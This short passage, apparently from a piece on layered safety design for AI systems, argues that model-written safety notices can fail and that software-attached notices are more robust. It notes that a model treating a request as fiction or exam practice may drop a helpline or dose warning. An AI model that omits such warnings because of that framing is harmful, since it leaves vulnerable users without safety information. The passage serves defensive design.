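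The soft layer can also fail along with the others if the model has to write the notice itself. A model that treats a request as fiction or exam practice may leave out a helpline or a warning about a medicine. Software that attaches the notice whenever an answer names a dose would still add it, however the user framed the request.
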